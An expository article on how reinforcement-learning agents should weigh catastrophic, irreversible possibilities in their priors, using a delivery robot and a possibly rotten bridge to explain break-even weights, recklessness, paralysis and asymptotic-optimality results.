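# How much weight an agent should give to catastrophic possibilities: recklessness, paralysis and the choice of prior

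## Why beliefs about untried disasters are hard to correct

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. It has to act to find out how its surroundings respond, but some actions do irreparable damage. Before it tries such an action, the agent has only its starting beliefs and what it can infer from safer experience. Those beliefs can lead it into a disaster or keep it away from something harmless and useful, and experience corrects them less than one might expect.

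### The agent, the environment and the prior

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the general problem in terms of a history, a policy and an environment. For a delivery robot that makes one trip per time step, the *history* is the record of everything it has done, observed and earned. A *policy*, such as "take the long road unless it is raining", is a rule that uses the history to choose the next action or to assign probabilities to the possible actions. The *environment*, here the town with its traffic and river, determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history and the chosen action. Often the latest observation and action are enough to determine those probabilities. Such an environment is a *Markov decision process*, and its observations are called states. An example is a map where only the robot's current square and its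 action affect what happens next. A Markov decision process with a single state is a *bandit*, named after the slot machine, in which the agent only chooses which arm to pull.

Rewards that continue for ever can add up to infinity, so the agent discounts later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, define the *discounted value* of a policy as the expectation of

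(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The factor in front scales the sum so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of exactly 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. If the best route earns 1 per trip and the robot keeps to a road that earns 0.7 on average, its regret grows by 0.3 per trip. Designers of learning algorithms usually aim for sublinear regret, which means the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

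A *trap* defeats that aim. It is a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it has lost a large part of the attainable reward. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. The agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it earns 0 forever, whatever it does next. In a second environment, *a* and *b* swap roles. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no safe first move, so every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

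Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other state, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and studied agents whose performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment. They proved that, if the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, the exploration such agents need will, with probability 1, either destroy them or leave them unable to cause destruction, which the paper counts as incapacitation. An agent in a dangerous world therefore cannot safely explore enough to learn everything, and needs some knowledge that it did not get by trying things.

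Such knowledge can go in the *prior*, the probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses about the environment before it sees any evidence. The robot might start with 60% on "the footbridge is sound" and 40% on "the footbridge is rotten". The *support* of the prior is the set of hypotheses with more than zero probability. If the robot's designer had never thought of rot, "the footbridge is rotten" would be outside the support. The *posterior* is the agent's probabilities after it has taken its history into account. Knowledge can also come from a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that can choose an action in the agent's place, such as a human operator who takes over the controls. Kosoy calls the mentor an "advisor".

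### Bayes' rule when the agent stays away

Suppose the robot can take the long road, which earns 1 when the parcel arrives on time and 0 when it is late, or cross the footbridge, which it has never done. If the bridge is sound, every crossing earns 1. If it is rotten, the first crossing drops the robot into the river, where it earns 0 for ever. The two hypotheses agree about the road: parcels arrive on time in 70% of trips. With the 60/40 prior, crossing has an expected value of 0.6 and the road has 0.7, so the robot takes the road. (The two would tie at a 30% probability of rot, the *break-even weight* for this case.)

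Bayes' rule gives the ratio of the two weights after some evidence:

weight of "sound" ÷ weight of "rotten" = (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (probability of the evidence if sound ÷ probability of the evidence if rotten).

A parcel that arrives on time by road multiplies the ratio by 0.7 ÷ 0.7, and a late one multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.3. Both factors are 1, so the ratio is still 1.5 after a thousand trips. The robot has learned a great deal about the road without learning anything about the bridge.

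Evidence from the road cannot change the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities, but it can change the probabilities themselves. Suppose the robot also gives 20% weight to a third hypothesis, under which the road is on time in 90% of trips and the bridge is sound but slow, so that the other two shrink to 48% and 32%. As the robot finds that the road is on time in only 70% of trips, the third hypothesis loses probability and the other two gain it in proportion to their weights. The probability of a rotten bridge rises from 32% to almost 40%, although the robot has not been near the river. A rising probability of catastrophe therefore does not prove that the agent has found evidence of danger.

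A crossing would change the ratio at once. If rotten planks always give way, one safe crossing reduces the probability that the planks are rotten to zero. If rotten planks give way only once in ten crossings, ten safe crossings reduce that probability from 40% to about 19%. But the robot never crosses, because its belief that the planks may be rotten keeps it on the road.

Leike proved that if the true environment has positive prior weight, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the truth with probability 1. There is no such guarantee for policies it does not follow. The agent may underrate a better policy and, because it never follows that policy, never find out. Leike also used pairs of hypotheses like the two about the bridge to build an extreme prior, the "dogmatic prior", which keeps an agent following almost any chosen policy.

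The problem can also arise without a Bayesian prior. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) studied a learner that fits a reward model to its data at each step and pulls the arm the model ranks highest, with no deliberate exploration. They define a *decoy* as a false model that is correct about the arm it ranks best, although another arm is better. If the bridge is sound, the belief that it is rotten is a decoy. For finite sets of possible models, they proved that if a decoy exists, then after one initial sample of each arm the learner has a positive, though possibly very small, chance of pulling the decoy arm forever. If there is no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically.

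Their theorem also shows how an agent that never explores can still correct a false belief. If the average rewards of two arms add up to a known total, pulling one arm also gives the agent information about the other, so it won't stay stuck on the worse arm. Safe experience corrects a belief about an untried action when the agent already knows something that connects the two. The theorem's assumption about starting data is harder to apply to traps, because sampling each arm once would require the robot to make the crossing it fears.

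### What could count against a feared disaster

A *catastrophe hypothesis* is a hypothesis that some particular action or event leads into a trap. The bridge can illustrate three kinds of catastrophe hypothesis, which differ in the evidence that bears on them.

Rot may be visible from the bank as sagging or discoloured planks, which would let the robot learn about the danger without exposing itself to it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes an algorithm that lets a planetary rover learn about danger in this way. The rover starts on ground known to be safe and takes noisy measurements of safety where it stands. It is also given L, the most that safety can change per unit of distance. From these it computes a cautious lower estimate of safety at each place it has certified. If that estimate exceeds the danger threshold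 by 5 units and L is 1 unit per metre, ground up to 5 metres away passes the safety test. Before entering new ground, the rover also checks that it can get there and back through ground that has passed.

Murali and colleagues proved that a rover following these rules will, with a probability the designer sets in advance, never enter unsafe ground. On simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, it had no safety violations and found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method. The guarantee depends on the information the rover starts with about the safe patch, the effects of its own movements and the value of L. If a cliff were steeper than L allows, the rover would not detect it in time to avoid it.

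A crack inside the timber is different, because it shows only under load. A cracked bridge and a sound one look the same from the bank, so the robot can tell them apart only by crossing. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes the general point that an agent with no model of the environment can learn about unsafe transitions only through trial and error, which inevitably breaks the safety constraints. The paper's remedy starts with a rough model that lists, for each state and action, all the states that might follow. If every state on the list is safe, so is the action. For crossing the cracked bridge, the list includes ending up in the river, so the model doesn't help the robot find out whether the bridge is sound. A mentor who knows the bridge could cross in the robot's place, which would give the robot evidence without putting it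 at risk.

Other hypotheses cannot be refuted even by an agent that takes the risk. Suppose the robot has crossed a thousand times, and the hypothesis is that the bridge will collapse on some later crossing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a hypothesis *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, a finite number of observations eventually establishes it, and *refutable* if, whenever it is false, a finite number eventually rules it out. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable, since one white raven proves it, but no number of black ravens refutes it. Similarly, a collapse would prove the hypothesis about the bridge, but no number of safe crossings would refute it.

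Bayes' rule makes such beliefs somewhat easier to correct. If the prior spreads its weight over the dates on which a bridge might collapse, each safe crossing eliminates one date, and the total weight on a collapse shrinks towards zero without reaching it. But the weight on any given distant date does not fall relative to the weight on "never" until that date comes.

Other disasters would leave no trace in anything the agent could ever observe, whatever it did, so they matter only to an agent that cares about things it never observes. In Leike's framework they don't affect the value of any policy, because the agent receives its reward together with its observations. Two hypotheses that agree on everything the agent could receive under every policy therefore also agree on the value of every policy.

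An *unfalsifiable catastrophe hypothesis* is one that no observation can count against, either ever or while the agent avoids the feared action. The hypothesis that there is a hidden crack is unfalsifiable only as long as the robot keeps to the road and sees no one else cross.

### Recklessness and paralysis

If an agent gives a catastrophe zero prior probability, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is zero. Suppose a sagging plank is a hundred times more likely on a rotten bridge than on a sound one. A robot that starts with a 1% probability that the bridge is rotten will raise it to about 50% when it sees the plank and turn back, while one that starts at zero will stay at zero and cross.

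Positive weight guards against this, because, as Cohen and colleagues note, a Bayesian agent's credence in a true hypothesis goes to zero only if it started there. But positive weight alone is not enough. If the crack is hidden and the prior gives it one chance in a million, the robot still crosses, and it updates only after it has fallen into the river.

An agent that gives too much weight to a catastrophe won't run the test that would reduce that weight. If the robot puts 40% on "rotten" when the bridge is sound, it keeps to the road and forgoes about 300 units of reward per thousand trips. Its records don't show the loss, because the road yields just the reward the robot expected. Ebtekar and Cohen make the same point about Bayes-optimal agents in general, which may never come to act optimally if they expect to lose too much by exploring.

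"Reckless" and "paralysed" describe how behaviour fits the true environment, so we can't infer either from the prior alone. A simulation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one prior in two settings. Each run has two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 0.7 arm also carries a small chance of a reward of −1000, a loss the agent could not recover within the run. A Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward starts with a 1% probability that its world is risky.

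When 99% of the worlds were actually risky, that agent had a catastrophe rate of 0.65 and a median regret of 609.6. With the same prior, it had a catastrophe rate of 0.015 and a median regret of 0.4 when only 1% of the worlds were risky.

Aryal and colleagues also tested an agent that plans for the worse of the two kinds of world without assigning the risk a probability. In the mostly risky setting, its catastrophe rate was 0.04 and its median regret was 9.6, the same as those of a Bayesian agent with the correct 99% prior. In the mostly safe setting, it had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent, because it pulled the poorer arm 99 times even though the better one was almost always harmless.

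## Calculating the weight at which an agent stops exploring

The robot was indifferent between the road and the footbridge at a 30% probability of rot. That threshold depended on the road being worth 0.7 and the trap 0, and it changes a great deal if either value changes.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a known action, such as taking the road, earns *s* at every step, so that its discounted value is also *s*. An untried action earns 1 at every step if it is harmless. If it is a trap, the agent receives −*L* at every step from then on, and a single try reveals which it is. An agent that gives the trap a weight of *w* expects the following value from trying:

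(1 − w) × 1 + w × (−L) = 1 − w(1 + L).

Trying is worthwhile only if this is more than *s*, which means

w < (1 − s) ÷ (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even weight. With s = 0.5 it takes these values:

| Loss per step in the trap (L) | Break-even weight | As a chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |
| 999 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |

In the last row, the agent's behaviour depends on whether its prior is 4 in 10,000 or 6 in 10,000, and few designers could justify choosing one number over the other. For any positive *w*, a large enough *L* will stop the agent.

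Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer: treat if the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. For the robot, staying on the road corresponds to treatment and a rotten bridge to disease. Staying gains s + L if the bridge is rotten and loses 1 − s if it is sound. Substituting these for B and H gives (1 − s) ÷ (1 + L) again.

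Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula works only if the probability and the utilities are independent. Otherwise the same bad outcome enters the calculation twice. A designer would make a similar mistake by raising *w* because a fall into the river would be terrible, when *L* already includes that harm.

### What each error costs

Suppose that L = 999 and that 1% of bridges like this one are rotten. A robot with w = 0 expects a value of 1 from crossing, so it crosses. The true expected value of crossing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 999 = −9, compared with 0.5 for the road. Out of a hundred such robots, 99 do better than they would have on the road by 0.5 each, and one does worse by 999.5. A designer who watched only a few of them would probably conclude that w = 0 was a good choice.

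Now suppose the bridge is harmless and the robot starts with w = 0.001, which is small but twice the break-even weight. The robot values crossing at 0.999 − 0.999 = 0, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from the road, so it stays on the road forever and gives up half the attainable value.

Whether that robot has made a mistake depends on how often such bridges are rotten. If one in a thousand is rotten, staying on the road is the right policy, even though it wastes half the value at the other 999. If only one in a million is rotten, the prior is too high. A single robot's loss looks the same in both cases, so judging the prior requires evidence about many bridges.

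### Releasing the agent with a safe test

The robot may be able to get out of this position by running a test from the bank. Suppose an inspection always passes a sound bridge and passes a rotten one 10% of the time. A pass is then ten times as likely if the bridge is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The robot starts with *w* = 0.004, eight times the break-even weight of 0.0005 for *L* = 999. A pass divides the odds of rot, 0.004 ÷ 0.996, by ten, so *w* falls to about 0.0004. This is below the break-even weight, so the robot crosses.

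We can also work out how much the inspection is worth before the robot sees the result. There is a 99.6% chance that the bridge is sound and passes, for a value of 1, and a 0.04% chance that it is rotten but passes anyway, for a value of −999. In the remaining 0.36% of cases, the bridge fails and the robot keeps its 0.5. The expected value with the inspection is therefore about 0.598, so the robot should be willing to give up almost 0.1 of its long-run value for it.

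With *w* = 0.01, a pass would lower the weight only to about 0.001, and the robot would stay on the road whatever the result. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same principle to medical tests, which are useful only if their results are likely to affect treatment. But passing two independent inspections would give the robot a combined likelihood ratio of 100 and lower *w* to about 0.0001. Together, the two inspections would raise the robot's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.9. A robot that evaluates one test at a time would never run the first. Independence matters here too, because a second look at the same planks with the same camera may repeat the first error.

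### Small risks that accumulate

So far the bridge has been either rotten or sound, and one crossing has been enough to find out which. Other dangers arise anew with each crossing, such as a gust of wind that has a 1% chance of blowing the robot off. The chance of surviving 100 independent crossings is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the robot ends up in the river 63% of the time. This is close to the misinformed agent's 65% catastrophe rate in the simulation by Aryal and colleagues, where the regret figures imply a 1% risk per pull over 100 pulls. Cohen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to prove that agents which keep exploring are eventually destroyed or incapacitated. If each of *n* attempts has a risk of at least ε, the chance of surviving them all is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as *n* grows.

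The formula for a single revealing try is therefore far too generous for a risk that returns. If each crossing has a probability *p* of ending in the trap, the value *V* of always crossing satisfies

V = (1 − p)[(1 − γ) + γV] − pL.

Setting V equal to *s* gives the break-even risk per crossing. With γ = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is about 1% for L = 0, compared with 50% from the one-try formula, and about 0.05% for L = 9, compared with 5%. An agent that checks each crossing against the one-try threshold would accept a series of risks that it would reject if it added them up.

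### How horizon and discounting move the threshold

The discount factor γ does not appear in the one-try formula because the prize and the loss both start immediately and last forever. It matters when one of them starts later or ends sooner.

When a failed try loses only one step of reward, a more patient agent has more reason to explore. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The prior assigns a 25% chance that the second action gives 1 from the start and a 50% chance that it never does. Trying it once, and returning to the first action if it fails, has an expected value of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, the most it can expect from any later try is about 0.455, so it should stop.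 In this example a try is worthwhile only if it has at least a 1 in 11 chance of success. With γ = 0.999, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 would be enough, because losing one step matters much less.

Dimitrakakis, in *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds*, derives a more general rule for bandits. Suppose no arm has an expected reward below 0, the known arm yields *s*, and there is an even chance that another arm is better by at least δ. Exploring is then worthwhile if the discount factor γ is greater than (s − δ) ÷ s. For s = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, γ must be above 0.8, which means looking about five steps ahead. If the worst arm could average −999 per step, the same rule requires a γ of about 0.9999, or roughly 10,000 steps. The rule needs a lower limit on expected rewards, and Dimitrakakis notes that without one, exploratory actions would be too risky. It also assumes that the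 agent can drop a bad arm and return to the known one, so a longer horizon can make up for a large mistake only if the mistake isn't permanent.

Discounting has a more worrying effect when the disaster is delayed. If the untried action pays 1 for *d* steps and only then leads to −L for ever, the break-even weight becomes

(1 − s) ÷ (γᵈ(1 + L)).

With s = 0.5, L = 9 and γ = 0.99, delaying the disaster by 100 steps raises the threshold from 5% to about 14%. A delay of 300 steps raises it above 100%, so the agent takes the action even if it is certain the disaster will follow. No change to the prior would prevent this, because it results from how heavily the agent discounts a loss that far away.

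### How the quality of the status quo moves it

A good status quo makes an agent cautious because it leaves little to gain from exploring. With L = 9, the break-even weight is 10% if the known action is worth nothing, 5% if it is worth 0.5 and only 0.1% if it is worth 0.99. Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately use this effect to design an agent that avoids novelty because it is accustomed to near-maximal reward.

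The effect also explains how a dogmatic prior keeps an agent on its current policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes such a prior as restricting exploration to cases where the expected future payoff falls below a preset level. Suppose the prior gives 95% to the hypothesis that any departure from the current policy leads to zero reward forever. With L = 0, the agent departs only if *s* is below 0.05, so even a very poor policy can be enough to keep it from exploring.

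In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of calculation to the decision whether to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. He assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average without such AI and 1,400 years if it succeeds, and that failure kills everyone at once. In the formula, s is 40 ÷ 1,400 and L is 0, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 97%. If success brought only 60 years, the break-even probability would be 33%.

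The 97% cut-off depends heavily on how one values distant years. With constant death rates and a 3% annual discount, the same life expectancies give a cut-off of about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. Bostrom finds that discounting favours a later launch in his basic model, but can favour an earlier one if life after success would be much better, because waiting delays the improvement. He also counts only the interests of existing people. If future generations count too, existential risk becomes a central concern, as he notes, and the 97% cut-off no longer applies.

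The value scale matters as much as the length of the future. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance per year of ending humanity, a figure he invented for illustration. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If the returns to consumption diminish faster, the best plan is to run it for 4.5 years with a 4% risk, and if they diminish faster still, for 2.4 years with a 2% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the best plan on all three scales is not to run the AI at all.

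In the break-even formula, the acceptable risk depends heavily on the scale. On the 4% scale, life today has a utility of 6, death has 0, and even infinite consumption cannot raise utility above 7. Life today is therefore worth 6/7 of the best possible outcome, so no single gamble on greater wealth is worth more than a 1 in 7 risk of extinction.

### Two worlds with opposite traps

All these calculations take *w* as given. In Kosoy's pair of environments, the action that earns 1 per step in one world is the trap in the other, which shows why an agent can't always learn *w* from data. If a policy's first move is *a*, the safe action in the first world, with probability *q*, it can achieve at most *q* in the first world and 1 − *q* in the second. These limits add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected value of 0.5 in each world, half of what was attainable.

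A Bayesian agent chooses *a* if it thinks the first world is more than 50% likely, and *b* if it thinks that world is less likely than that. Two agents with priors of 51% and 49% therefore act differently, and neither can collect evidence before it moves. The agent learns which world it is in from its first reward, but by then it may be in the trap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because the agent can't neglect an unexplored action that might lead to paradise, but can't risk trying it when it might also lead to disaster.

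The difficulty remains even when the agent has a safe option. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that in each of *T* rounds either commits to an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives no information about what committing would have earned. In one world, committing earns 1 every time. In the other, every situation is so unfamiliar that a single commitment can lose an amount proportional to *T*. An agent that never commits forgoes *T* in the good world. An agent that commits must first do so without any evidence about which world it is in, and in the bad world it loses an amount proportional to *T* on that first commitment. Any strategy therefore has regret that grows in proportion to *T* in at least one of the two worlds.

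Liaw and Plaut do obtain sublinear regret if the inputs come from a fixed distribution, if committing is beneficial in the most familiar situation, and if rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent can then learn near the safe case and work outwards, much as the rover did on Mars. It can also learn from a mentor, and Plaut and colleagues prove a sublinear regret bound for that case. Without a mentor or a known connection between safe experience and the feared action, the agent's first move depends on the prior alone.

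## Leaving disasters out of the prior

If an agent's first move depends only on its prior, a designer can get it to act by giving traps zero weight. Designers usually do this by making a technical assumption about the environment that excludes disasters along with other possibilities, rather than by removing catastrophic hypotheses one by one.

### Forms of restriction

The usual assumption, that the agent can get from every state to every other, makes the environment a *communicating* Markov decision process. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) uses the slightly larger *weakly communicating* class, which also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Both definitions concern which states the agent can reach, but for traps, the reward it can earn there matters more. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of stirring cream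 into coffee, which is irreversible but may be just what someone wants. It defines an environment as *recoverable* if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. A town with a rotten bridge is not recoverable, because the best average is 0.7 from the road and 0 from the river.

Periodic resets have the same effect, because a robot that falls in the river is regularly taken out again. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious version, in which the designer measures regret only from the agent's current state. A robot at the bottom of the river then has zero regret, since nothing it could do from there would earn more.

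A designer with an explicit prior can instead delete every hypothesis that contains a trap and rescale the rest. Under the 60/40 prior, this gives "the footbridge is sound" a probability of 1, so the robot crosses.

Cut-offs exclude disasters less directly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda (2023)*, Kosoy's overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, discusses limits on the computing resources that a hypothesis may use. These limits are meant to make the agent computable and have no particular connection with danger. A limit on complexity removes complicated traps and opportunities alike, but keeps any trap that is easy to describe. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that start with a finite set of hypotheses and add more over time. Such an agent may not add the hypothesis about the rotten bridge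 until after it has crossed.

A cut-off on probability can delete hypotheses that are too unlikely to matter individually but would change the decision together. Suppose that L = 999, so that the break-even weight for crossing is 0.0005, and that the designer deletes every hypothesis with a weight below 0.0002. No deleted hypothesis has enough weight to stop the robot from crossing by itself. But if the prior lists ten separate ways for the bridge to fail, each with a weight of 0.0001, their total weight is 0.001, which is enough to keep the robot on the road. The cut-off deletes all ten, and the robot crosses. If the designer had combined them into the single hypothesis "the bridge fails", the cut-off would not have deleted it. A designer therefore has to compare the total weight deleted with the break-even weight at the actual stakes.

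The mildest restriction allows traps only where prior knowledge places them. In some of the work that Plaut and colleagues review, the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic. In other work, it knows one fully safe policy and is periodically reset. In Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope", the agent starts with actions known to be safe. Exploring these may reveal more safe actions to explore in turn, much as the Mars rover extended its safe ground. With a rich prior, though, the agent can identify new safe actions only approximately.

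### What the restriction buys

Without traps, an agent can learn from its mistakes at a known rate. Leike cites a regret bound by Auer and colleagues that is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

d × S × √(A × t),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and t the number of steps. The *diameter* d is the number of steps the agent needs on average to get from one state to any other. The average loss per step falls with the square root of time, so a hundred times as many steps reduce it to a tenth. If the town has a river with no way out, d is infinite and the bound is empty.

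In communicating environments with few states, an agent can also come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in polynomial time. One method is *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates, and draws again, so it only has to plan for one hypothesis at a time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that a variant of this method has sublinear regret in very general environments, provided they are recoverable. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) explains why some such condition is unavoidable, using the same kind of two-world example as Kosoy.

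The bridge example shows why the condition is needed. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the bridge is rotten and draws a new hypothesis before each trip. On each trip it has a 1% chance of drawing "sound" and crossing. Taking the road provides no evidence about the bridge, so this chance never falls. Over a hundred trips, the robot has a 63% chance of crossing at least once, whereas a Bayes-optimal robot with the same beliefs would never cross.

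Bayes-optimal planning would avoid this, but Kosoy's overview argues that when there are traps, even approximating it is *NP-hard*, including with only a few deterministic hypotheses. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. A patient robot must pass 50 junctions, turning left or right at each, and cannot go back. Its prior contains a few hundred hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, any one of three turns, such as left at junction 4, right at 19 or left at 33, leads to the depot and a reward of 1 from then on. A robot that misses all three ends up in the river. Until it arrives, the robot learns only that none of its turns so far has led to the depot, so its plan amounts to a single list of 50 turns. There are about 10¹⁵ such lists, and the best one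 reaches the depot under hypotheses with the greatest total weight. Finding it is the maximum satisfiability problem, a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

If the robot could start again after a failure, it could avoid this difficulty by turning left everywhere on the first run and right everywhere on the second. Under every hypothesis, one of the runs would reach the depot.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Brunskill's *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* reports that an agent can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently for many problems where the true world belongs to a finite set. In experiments, this policy did substantially better than a leading algorithm with a formal learning guarantee. The difficulty of planning around traps also gives a designer no reason to believe they don't exist. Kosoy's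 overview says the assumption that there are no traps is "obviously not true" of the real world, which has cliffs, for example.

Assuming that states are more connected than they are can hurt an agent's performance even where nothing is dangerous. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes (2018)* considers learners whose list of states includes some that are impossible to reach. Many standard algorithms assume that a state they have never seen is reachable and highly rewarding, so they keep trying to reach it, and their regret grows in proportion to time. The paper's algorithm learns to disregard unreachable states, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of time.

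### Curiosity and destruction

A designer might keep every trap in the prior's support and still want the agent to eventually act optimally in any world. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines this aim precisely. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero. Because both versions measure from the current position, an agent already caught in a trap, such as the robot in the river, satisfies them.

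Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent could meet the strong version in the setting they studied. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later presented an agent, Inq, that meets it in all computable probabilistic environments, provided its horizon is bounded. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

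The theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* applies to Inq and to any other agent of this kind. It holds for any event, the most alarming being the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε.

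The theorem makes a "No Heaven" assumption, which says that in the true environment the agent's value eventually stays below some fixed bound less than 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not fill nearly all of its horizon. Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far end the same way even where the assumption fails.

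The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has crossed the bridge in a high wind twice and survived, and never does so again, although the wind keeps returning. Now consider a second environment that is identical up to the third windy crossing, after which every reward is 1 forever. This environment is computable if the first one is, so the guarantee covers it too. The robot never makes the third crossing, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. But in the second environment, crossing on any windy day would have a value of 1, while "No Heaven" keeps the value of what the robot does instead clearly below 1. The gap never shrinks to zero, which contradicts the guarantee.

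The same argument works for a fourth crossing or a thousandth, so the robot must cross in high wind infinitely often. If each crossing has at least a 1% chance of ending in the river, the robot is certain to end up there eventually. Cohen and colleagues prove the general statement, their "Try Everything" lemma, for every computable policy and any number of consecutive steps. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, that either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop recurring with any positive frequency.

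One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent has to jump.

The theorem applies even to an agent whose prior covers all computable environments, and therefore every computable trap. It depends on a standard of success under which past disasters don't count, and on an endless supply of imagined paradises. The proof would not apply if a designer excluded those paradises. It also would not apply if the designer settled for Bayes-optimality, because a Bayes-optimal agent may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

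Their simulation shows that positive weight on traps is not enough to protect agents that explore in this way. Each cell of a 10 × 10 grid had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents started with a uniform prior over four possible contents, so they gave each unseen cell a 25% chance of being a trap. Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, one of which used posterior sampling, explored until they fell into a trap. Averaged over 20 runs, they did worse than an agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

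Traps were very common on that grid, and the theorem doesn't specify how soon disaster will happen. If the chance of disaster per attempt is tiny and attempts become rare, an agent might finish a long working life unharmed. The theorem is therefore stronger as an objection to asymptotic optimality as a goal than as a forecast for any particular machine.

### Agents that assume the best

Optimistic agents are the simplest example of fearlessness. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes a version for deterministic environments. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses with no probabilities attached. It finds the hypothesis under which it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that hypothesis, the agent deletes it, along with any others the observation rules out, and chooses again in the same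 way from those left.

If the true environment is on the list, the agent eventually acts optimally from whatever situation it is then in. Because the list is finite, only finitely many hypotheses can be contradicted, so the agent eventually settles on one that its observations will never contradict. That hypothesis predicted at least as much reward as the agent could get in the true environment, and since its predictions keep coming true, the agent gets the predicted reward.

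Sunehag and Hutter also give an upper limit on the number of bad steps. With γ = 0.99 and ten hypotheses, the agent takes at most about 4,600 steps on which it falls short of the best value still attainable by more than 1% of the maximum. In stochastic environments, observations may never rule out a hypothesis completely, so the agent drops any hypothesis under which the history is less than *z* times as probable as under the hypothesis that fits it best. With 101 hypotheses and *z* = 0.001, the agent has at least a 90% chance of eventually getting as close to optimal as one likes.

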